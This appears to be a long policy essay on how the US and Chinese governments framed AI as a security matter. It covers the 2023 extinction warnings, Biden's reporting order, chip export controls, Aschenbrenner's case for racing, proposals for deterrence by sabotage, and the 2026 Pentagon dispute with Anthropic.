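"Risk" made up 42.24 per cent of the codings in Biden's order. The commission's report contained 696 references to China. A 2020 Congressional Research Service report had an even stronger military focus, and "militarisation" made up 43.7 per cent of its codings.

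Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that institutions frame AI according to their mandates, so a national security commission focuses on adversaries and a White House policy office on regulation. The difference may instead reflect who was president, since most of the threat-based texts date from Donald Trump's first term. They call the evidence for this inconclusive, and one of Trump's own orders, from December 2020, used the language of risk. Part of the contrast in the table may also come from the type of document, because an executive order gives instructions to agencies and will mention regulation often whoever writes it.

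Most texts by scientists and technical organisations treated humanity as the referent object. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay was an exception, casting the United States as defender of the free world against China. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement as threat-based and the IDAIS statements as risk-based, on the grounds that the latter invoke no extraordinary measures. One could reasonably swap these labels, because the Center's statement uses the word "risk", names no enemy and requests no particular action, while the first IDAIS statement calls for the compulsory shutdown of AI systems and all their copies.

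They conclude that governments should manage AI as a risk and, in time, return it to ordinary politics. They also argue that the danger a government has in mind matters more than whether it aims to protect the nation or humanity. For instance, if the US government made companies guard their models against Chinese theft, it would also keep those models from terrorists, making everyone somewhat safer. If it mainly wanted to win a race, the same concern for national security would make agreement harder.

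This is sensible, but the counts cannot establish it. The study covers one country and few texts, and long documents dominate the totals. It reports no check on whether a second reader would have assigned the same codes. Both researchers work for the study's funder, an organisation devoted to global catastrophic risks. Above all, the frequency of a word does not show whether an audience accepted a claim or what officials did next. The preference for risk language comes from theory, and the study's main example of that language, Biden's order, was in force for less than fifteen months.

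### The reporting duty in Biden's order

The order was the American government's most substantial action on AI in the year of the warnings, though it is hard to say how much they influenced it. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who oversaw the work, told the Associated Press that Biden had also been watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) includes none of the large measures that had been demanded, such as a pause, licensing or a new regulator. The part of the order with legal force over AI companies concerned national security rather than the threat to humanity described in the warnings.

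That part required companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, roughly five times what outsiders estimate GPT-4 needed. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Companies had to report their training plans, their security, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model cause harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose the clusters' location and total computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* explains.

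Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that presidents could direct private industry for national defence. The legal publication Lawfare points out that he used only Title VII, which lets officials gather information, and not Title I, which contains the act's main power to compel companies.

Republicans still objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. At one hearing, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House committee on energy and commerce, called it inconsistent because he had not used the act to speed up permits for semiconductor plants (Axios, *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI*, 2023). At another House hearing, the opening speaker complained that Congress had never authorised the president to regulate AI differently from other technologies. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation,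 a free-market lobby, went further and shared Hobson and Corry's fear of a permanent emergency. Its *Letter for the Record AFPF on the Defense Production Act* (2024) accuses Biden of inventing "a never-ending crisis" that moved economic power from Congress to the presidency.

The reporting duty was milder than this suggests. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that drug makers and aircraft manufacturers report similar things without anyone speaking of an emergency. Only the legal basis was extraordinary, and the critics had a fair point about who decided, since one man had signed the rule and no legislature had voted on it. The rule required only disclosure from the most powerful companies, so officials could have learned that a model had failed a safety test but could not have used the rule to stop its release. There is no public evidence that the rule prevented any harm.

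Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed another, directing his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old one (Federal Register, 2025). The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent regulation in September 2024, over the objections of the Americans for Prosperity Foundation among others, but had not finished it. On this evidence, the reporting duty did not entrench anyone's power. But because it depended on a single signature, it was easy to undo and therefore poor protection. An election ended it although the danger remained.

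### Did companies warn of catastrophe to shut out rivals?

Critics of the 2023 warnings suspected an early stage of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. They thought the leading companies were exaggerating the danger so that governments would adopt expensive rules that only those companies could afford. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether it was all a marketing ploy. In October 2023, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, said that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models.

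The companies certainly had a motive. In a memo leaked in early May 2023, a Google researcher warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had any lasting advantage over people who built and shared models freely. At the Senate hearing two weeks later, Altman said that having only a few companies at the leading edge carried dangers but also had benefits, because officials would have fewer companies to watch. But he also asked senators to put the pressure on OpenAI and Google and to spare start-ups, open-source projects and independent researchers. That only partly answers the charge, because a start-up that is exempt while small will face the rules once it grows into a serious competitor.

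Marcus, another witness, warned that a badly designed regulatory system might only "keep out the little players". Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said agencies usually end up controlled by those they regulate, and suggested letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead.

Jeremy Howard, an Australian AI researcher and teacher, made the strongest case against licensing in his July 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. His case does not assume that anyone acts in bad faith. He argued that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee its safety without knowing how people will use it. A government that wants to control models during development must therefore restrict who may have them. The few companies and agencies with full access would hold enormous power over everyone else, and the imbalance would grow as AI became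 more capable. Howard wanted governments to regulate uses and leave the technology open, so that many people could study it and build defences.

Howard identifies a real way for power to become entrenched, even if every warning is sincere. The argument's weakness is the assumption that defenders with open models will outmatch attackers with the same models. That may be true of software, where a good patch can protect millions of machines. It is much less certain for engineered diseases, and nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it.

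The list of signatories counts against the charge that the warnings were meant to keep out competitors. Of the first fifty names on the Center for AI Safety's list, twenty belong to people at companies that develop AI models. The rest, mostly academics, include Alan Robock, a climate scientist known for his work on nuclear winter, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, and Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief. It is hard to see what any of them would gain from OpenAI's market share. Hinton had left Google the same month the statement was published, to speak freely. A few others, such as Bill Gates, had money at stake, and some researchers depend on donors who care about existential risk, but that is a different interest from keeping out competitors.

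People who support a rule on principle can help those who support it out of self-interest. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers for the business. In AI, however, the harshest proposal for open models came from the IDAIS academics, the Baptists in this analogy. They wanted governments to register every open-source copy of a powerful model, while Altman asked for leniency.

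Researchers who have looked for capture mostly fear that it will produce too little regulation. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers take up, thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academics. The outcomes that worried them were missing rules, weak rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. These are the impressions of a small group, but they fit what companies did when governments proposed actual laws:

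- **The European Union's AI Act.** In 2022 OpenAI urged officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves, according to documents that *Time* published in June 2023.
- **The US reporting duty.** As its deadlines approached in January 2024, the tech lobby joined Republicans and conservative activists in attacking it, as AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024) relates, although it applied only to the largest projects.
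- **California's SB 1047.** This 2024 bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required safety plans and a means of shutting models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first criticised it and then, after amendments, judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

The California bill is the best test of whether companies warned of catastrophe to burden their rivals, because it came close to what Altman had described to the Senate, with duties for the richest developers and an exemption for small ones. A company with that motive should have welcomed the bill. OpenAI said instead that such rules should be federal, though Congress showed no sign of passing any. This response fits a more modest kind of self-interest, in which a company asks for regulation in general to appear responsible,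 then resists each specific law. It also fits a company that meant what it said in 2023 and changed its mind as competition grew. The public record does not show which explanation is correct, but Anthropic chose differently, so the companies did not act as a bloc.

In May 2025, two years after he asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman told senators that making companies get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

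## AI as a contest between states, 2018–2025

Altman's 2025 appeal to America's lead drew on a view of AI that was older than the extinction warnings. American journalists were already writing about a new cold war over the technology by mid-2018, as He and Heeks recount in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*. That August, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in the age of AI. It asked for $32 billion a year in civilian research money by 2026 and wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips.

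In Washington, then, the first referent object was the nation. The warnings of 2023 added humanity for a while, and some people appealed to both. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the extinction statement in May 2023. Two months later he told Congress that AI could gravely threaten national security within two or three years, and that a pause would hand power to America's adversaries, as Abiri notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). By 2025 American officials seldom mentioned the survival of humanity.

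### Chip export controls

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, without a licence. Officials said China used such chips to modernise its armed forces, including its nuclear weapons, and to watch its own people, but they did not mention loss of control over AI.

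The department tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the controls to most of the world. Eighteen allies could buy freely, and about 120 countries faced limits, including the NATO members Poland and Portugal. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy nothing. The rule also covered the weights of the strongest closed models. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced the end of the rule, complaining that it burdened American firms and offended friendly governments.

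The US Commerce Department used a 2018 law to restrict exports of AI chips to China. Export control is a routine power, but governments had usually aimed it at particular weapons or military buyers, whereas these controls were meant to hold back computing across a whole country. The law exempts the controls from the usual public consultation and most court review, so those affected could lobby but had little chance of overturning them. The controls restrained Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, but did not limit what American developers could train.

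The US government has also been willing to relax its export controls for money, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they guard against a threat to the nation's survival. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD sell some weaker chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell its stronger H200 chip there for a 25 per cent cut.

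Whether the controls slowed China is disputed. Abiri thinks they achieved little. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched a leading OpenAI model using chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first controls. The model's reported training cost was about $6 million, although Abiri grants that full development probably cost much more.

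There is also good evidence on the other side. Abiri cites an estimate that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, and DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Scores also converge when a test becomes too easy for every model. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese open models are still some months behind the leading American ones, which is a real lead but a much shorter one than Sullivan wanted.

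### China's own securitisation of AI

China's leaders were also making AI a security matter in these years, partly for reasons of their own. Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) argued that the central government did this to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. This audience differs from the parliament in the missile story because Beijing can act without anyone's vote, but it needs provincial officials to build computing centres and companies to invest in chips. Zeng traced the security claims to old anxieties about Chinese technology and to the Party's concern for its own hold on power, both heightened by great-power tension. He thought the claims could backfire, since an inward-looking, nationalist policy might damage the industry it was meant to strengthen.

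Xi Jinping told the Politburo in October 2018 that China must take the high ground in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he called on the country to master advanced chips and basic software, and warned of unprecedented risks. AI may be just the latest part of the "comprehensive securitization" of Chinese science and technology policy, which *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (2026) dates to 2012, the year Xi became party leader.

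ChatGPT's success intensified this contest. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes Chinese fears of losing ground to the United States and of losing ideological control at home. *A Reshaped World?*, an article by scholars at Huaqiao University published in translation by CSIS, predicts that the leading country in AI will gain power over technical standards, productivity and the flow of information.

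The two fears required opposite policies, since companies needed freedom to catch up but chatbots had to be censored in case they criticised the Party. Regulators settled on a compromise in July 2023. According to Abiri, they dropped a draft requirement that every service obtain a licence before launch, along with an unrealistic demand for truthful output. They kept security assessments, the registration of algorithms and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". So China also loosened its rules to compete, but only where doing so did not threaten the Party's control. Abiri warns that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from published speeches and successive drafts, because it holds no open hearings.

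Chinese officials presented themselves as speaking for all countries. At the UN Security Council in July 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing the progress of others. That November, a Chinese vice minister told the British AI summit that all countries had an equal right to develop AI. In *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024), a study of how Beijing uses security claims about humanity and nature, Vuori observes that such claims tend to obscure who is making them, which gives moral weight to narrower interests. When a state makes them, it is also seeking recognition as a major power. Vuori's main cases are the Cold War, nuclear weapons, climate change and terrorism, but the observation applies equally well to Zhang's speech and to American talk of the free world.

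Each government appears to overrate the other's ambition. Zeng (2025) found in *International Affairs* that Chinese strategists admired American AI and wrote about catching up, while many people in Washington believed China was already ahead. A commentary in The Wire China argues that China does not appear to be racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most things a person can. But public writings are weak evidence about secret programmes, and a country that is catching up looks much like one that is racing. Scholars call this a security dilemma, in which each side sees the other's defensive steps as preparations for attack.

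One example of the dilemma came in the summer of 2025, when Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again. Within weeks, Chinese regulators were treating the concession as a security threat. They summoned Nvidia over possible hidden access to the chips and discouraged Chinese firms from buying them.

China's measures entrench the Party's power because they bind companies but not the Party, no independent court can strike them down, and none has an end date. However, the Party had most of this power before anyone worried about AI. Companies may be gaining power too. Wu (2025) finds that in both countries the technology industry increasingly regulates AI alongside central and local governments, even though each state claims to be defending national survival.

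### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the national view its fullest argument in June 2024, in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He had worked at OpenAI on controlling future AI systems. By then he was also an investor in AI, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) pointed out. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* contains most of the argument, which runs as follows:

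1. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would win wars. In 1991 a technological lead of twenty or thirty years let an American-led coalition crush Iraq's army in a hundred hours of ground fighting, with only 292 dead on its own side. Superintelligent researchers could produce a lead like that in a year or two, perhaps enough to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it could use them.
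2. China can compete. It makes usable chips, builds power stations much faster than the United States, and could steal the key algorithms, or a finished model, from poorly guarded American companies.
3. An authoritarian victory could be permanent, because obedient machines would replace the police and soldiers who might otherwise turn on a dictator.
4. A close race is the most dangerous kind. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to make its systems safe, but a country two months ahead could not.
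5. No treaty would hold, since a few months of secret work might give a cheat a decisive advantage.
6. The United States must therefore lock down its laboratories, build its data centres at home or in allied democracies, and win. Once it is clearly winning, it should offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

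In *Situational Awareness*, as summarised on his blog For Our Posterity, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner feared that new weapons or uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity, and he wanted the lead partly to allow time for safety work. In his account, humanity benefits if the right nation wins. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps' university press, takes this idea further and calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" for both winning the race and averting extinction.

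In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues that no AI could guarantee the destruction of a well-prepared nuclear force. Nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its controls off any network. Fearon thinks even a country with an enormous lead in AI would not dare to invade a nuclear power. He worries more that AI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction, a danger that a lead over China does little to reduce.

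Aschenbrenner models the last step, offering China terms after it has lost the race, on the nuclear non-proliferation regime. But the Soviet Union joined that regime as a superpower with a large arsenal. The United States had also proposed the Baruch Plan, which required a rival to trust it first, and that plan failed. Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike while the race is on.

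### Does the race defeat its own purpose?

Gideon Futerman, writing as Deogin, replied that summer in *Against Aschenbrenner*, which drew on Sears's theory. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity". He argued that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed only to describe. Once officials believe that supremacy means survival, they will race even if their rival is far behind, as the Americans did in the 1940s after the German bomb project had failed. This undermines the promise to use the lead for safety. To build a big lead, leaders must persuade the country that losing would be fatal, and they must then persuade the same people that slowing down is safe.

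He also found the argument circular. Aschenbrenner uses the national danger to show that a pause is impossible, then uses the impossibility of a pause to show that a national effort is the only option. If AGI costs as much as Aschenbrenner says, very few countries could attempt it, and jointly giving up a hugely expensive technology that does not yet exist would be easier than giving up a bomb they already have.

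Futerman relied too heavily on Sears's definition of macrosecuritisation failure, which already contains part of the conclusion he wanted. When a reader objected, he admitted that the definition was slippery. Other readers asked what to do if neither a pause nor an appeal to humanity had any chance in Washington, and he could offer only modest measures within ordinary politics.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended first that Congress fund an AI Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. AI and data-centre companies would get long contracts, and the programme would get the military's highest priority for supplies. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the armed forces. Congress did not create the programme. A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission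 to apply AI to scientific research. In his order he compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it is not a state project to build AGI.

Futerman and Corin Katzke soon attacked the idea in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accepted, for the sake of argument, Aschenbrenner's premises that superintelligence will be militarily decisive and that governments know it, and derived three dangers from them. A rival that expects to lose everything has reason to attack first. Both sides will rush, making them more likely to lose control of what they build. And the winning government, or whoever controls the system inside it, will no longer depend on the consent of soldiers, workers or voters. Aschenbrenner feared this third danger from dictators, and the paper extends it to whichever government wins.

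One paper concluded that the race is a trust dilemma rather than the prisoner's dilemma people tend to assume. In a trust dilemma, both sides prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, and each races only because it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a government values victory at 100, a lasting agreement at 70, and either defeat or disaster at 0. If racing while the other side holds back carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster and otherwise brings victory, its expected value is 90, so the government will break the agreement. If the risk is 40 per cent, the expected value is only 60, and the government will keep the agreement as long as it can see that the other side is keeping it too. If it thinks the other side is racing, it will race as well, because an even chance of winning,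 with the same risk of disaster, is worth 30 and losing is worth nothing.

The dispute therefore depends largely on how dangerous leaders think the technology is. Aschenbrenner believes a comfortable lead would give researchers time to work out how to control it, which puts him near the first case. Katzke and Futerman belong to the second. Their argument will not persuade a president who thinks the risk is small, and governments would still need a way to check on each other.

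Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree in the RAND collection about the speed of the AI race. Kreps argues that the danger is a long period when nobody knows how far anyone else has got, so a quick and open race could be safer. Brundage answers that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security. The chip rules and the calls to lock down laboratories support Brundage's view, because Kreps's argument depends on governments being open, and those that think they are in a race have become more secretive.

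### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different national strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Although Schmidt had chaired the 2018 commission and Wang was then running Scale AI, which had military contracts, all three rejected a Manhattan Project for AI. They argued that China would almost certainly notice such a project and either copy it or attack it.

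"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the great powers can already stop one another from dominating through AI. If one state tries, its rivals can hack the project, damage its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It suggests that states could make this deterrence more stable by, for example, stating in advance what would provoke an attack and building large data centres far from cities. It also proposes that states track chips and guard model weights to keep both from terrorists.

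The proposal has the great merit that it would restrain both the United States and China without requiring either to trust the other, which few national security arguments do. But nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, and there is no agreement on what a bid for superintelligence looks like. A breakthrough in algorithms might not require any unusual construction. Karl Mueller adds in the RAND collection that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's progress, right or wrong, and that the threat of retaliation deters covert sabotage poorly because the victim may not know whom to blame. A few officials on each side would also decide whether to attack, and nobody else could contest their decision beforehand.

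### From safety to security, 2025

The change of language became official in February 2025. At an AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future, and the American and British governments declined to sign the closing declaration. Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or free speech. In June the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

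The two changes looked alike, but Britain narrowed its focus to dangers that security officials recognise, while the United States turned a safety body partly into a tool of international competition. The British institute kept working on loss of control, and in July it announced a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems to human intentions. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The American centre was still to test models for cyber and biological dangers, but it was also to assess foreign systems and resist foreign rules on American companies. In September it published an unfavourable evaluation of DeepSeek.

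Companies adjusted quickly. In 2024 Altman called for "democratic AI" to stay ahead of "authoritarian AI", and Meta opened its models to the US military, as Freethink reports in *How AI is being drafted for a digital cold war*. When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, the largest developers all raised national security. The table mostly follows Abiri's account of their submissions.

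| Company | How it described the contest | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake America by 2030 | A voluntary partnership with the federal government, relief from state AI laws, freedom to train on copyrighted work |
| Google | A global competition that policy will decide | Federal law overriding state laws on frontier models |
| Anthropic | China building powerful systems with military uses, and American developers driven abroad by a lack of energy | Government tests of powerful models, stricter chip controls, more energy, faster adoption of AI by agencies |
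| Amazon | National security served by technological dynamism | Open markets |

The copyright request shows how broadly the argument can be applied. Mark Zuckerberg had already argued in his notes for a 2018 Senate hearing that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

Abiri calls the resulting doctrine the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country should go without safety rules until it has won. The doctrine holds only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules cause enough delay to matter, and arriving first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri denies all three. The case against the first is good, since the lead has been short. The second depends on the rule, because a duty to publish test results would take a rich company little time, while a licensing system could delay it by months. The third cannot be settled in general.

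Abiri also treats the companies as more united than they were. Government testing and stricter chip controls are forms of regulation, and the tests Anthropic requested would have applied to its own models. The argument about competition with China did not always succeed, either. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, which supporters said was necessary to avoid losing to China, but the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which achieved by executive order some of what Congress had refused.

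### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Security language can also weaken safety inside the armed forces. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare AI with nuclear engineering, where the arms race did not excuse vagueness. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found the study of risk, held that experts should measure a danger and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he suggested a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the risks of everyday life.

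Engineers then have to show that a particular system meets such a limit in a particular use. The most demanding grade of safety equipment, for example, may fail at most once in ten thousand times it is needed. AI companies use the same vocabulary but don't set numerical limits. They promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but do not say how likely a catastrophe would have to be before they held the model back. They also test general abilities, whereas an aviation regulator would test a particular aircraft for a particular purpose.

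Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the supposed race with China leaves the people who build AI systems to decide how many deaths are acceptable, because every month of testing looks like a risk if falling behind is the worst danger. Their main example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI. The Pentagon replaced it with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", although the Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models had inherent weaknesses and did not recommend them for operations.

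They show convincingly how the argument works, but the word "lowered" is a little misleading, because by their own account no government had ever set a threshold for AI that could be lowered. Their doubts about what the models can do now look mistaken. They also blame talk of existential risk for loose standards, although the scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety had asked for stricter ones. Their point about who decides still holds, and it matters more as systems become more capable.

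### When national measures protect everyone

The case for national measures is that states have money, laws and police, which humanity as a whole lacks. A government can, for example, require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders by comparing them with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and checking who the customer is. Even if the government only wants to protect its own cities, preventing the release of an engineered plague protects people everywhere and makes no other country less safe. The Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, and Trump's Action Plan of July 2025 kept the idea. None of this required a treaty, but a determined buyer can still order from a country without such rules.

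Guarding model weights is nearly as good. A company that expects spies to steal its model soon after training gains little by delaying the release for more tests, so better security makes delay more worthwhile. It also makes it possible to withdraw a model later. After the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, nobody could take them back. But secrecy that keeps out thieves can also keep out independent researchers, and Groves showed in the 1940s how much power it gives to insiders.

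National and shared security are positively linked when a measure that makes one state safer also makes others safer, and negatively linked when it makes others less safe. A rough test is whether a government would welcome its rival taking the same measure.

| Measure | Would a government welcome it from its rival? | Effect on shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Yes | Lower, especially if every supplier takes part |
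| Guarding model weights | Mostly, though its spies would not | Lower, if outsiders can still examine the models |
| Limiting chip sales | No | Fewer countries can build dangerous systems, but those shut out have more reason to distrust any agreement |
| Racing to superintelligence | No | Higher, unless the leader really does stop to make its systems safe |

Treating AI as a security threat tends to encourage cooperation between states when the danger is an accident, or a criminal whom both governments fear. It discourages cooperation when safety means being ahead, because two countries cannot both be ahead. The US chip controls could have either effect. They might allow time for safety work, or keep the number of developers small enough for an agreement to be practical. But the US government would have to use the time for safety work, and in 2025 the administration was allowing sales of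 the chips and urging US developers to go faster.

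## US national security orders against Anthropic, 2026

American officials had defended the chip controls by pointing to China, but in 2026 they twice used security powers against an American company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In June the Commerce Department ordered it to block all foreigners from using its two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign. The referent object was the American nation both times, but the threat changed from a supplier that might refuse a military request to a product that might help strangers break into computers.

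### The quarrel over "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin writes in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that relations stayed good until the end of 2025. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not see what officials asked Claude to do.

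That autumn the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. If he was right about the law, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not have limited surveillance much.

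Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft clauses by email from December. Newspapers reported the dispute in January, and Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on the abuse of AI by democracies. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on the 27th. If Anthropic still refused, Hegseth would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Biden had used that act only to collect information. The two threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to the armed forces and the second that they could not do without it.

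Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump accused the company on social media of endangering troops and national security, and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

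Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The scientists who asked for a pause in 2023 had made a similar objection to "unelected tech leaders", though they wanted to slow AI development. The audience that mattered to Hegseth and Trump was the federal bureaucracy, which complied. Within days the Treasury, the State Department and the federal housing finance regulator had all stopped using Claude.

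### Two statutes and two courts

After the announcement, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designations the next day under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
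| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the risk had grown as the company dealt with the Pentagon "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found almost nothing to support this. Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government's lawyers eventually stopped claiming that it could and raised the risk of poisoned updates instead. But the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it. The lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can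 inspect.

The procedure was also flawed. Pentagon rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it himself while negotiating with the company. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." The law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered, but Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees without mentioning any.

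Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by denying it a chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's directive exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote, a line Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quoted the next day.

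In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude therefore stayed in force even while Anthropic was winning in California.

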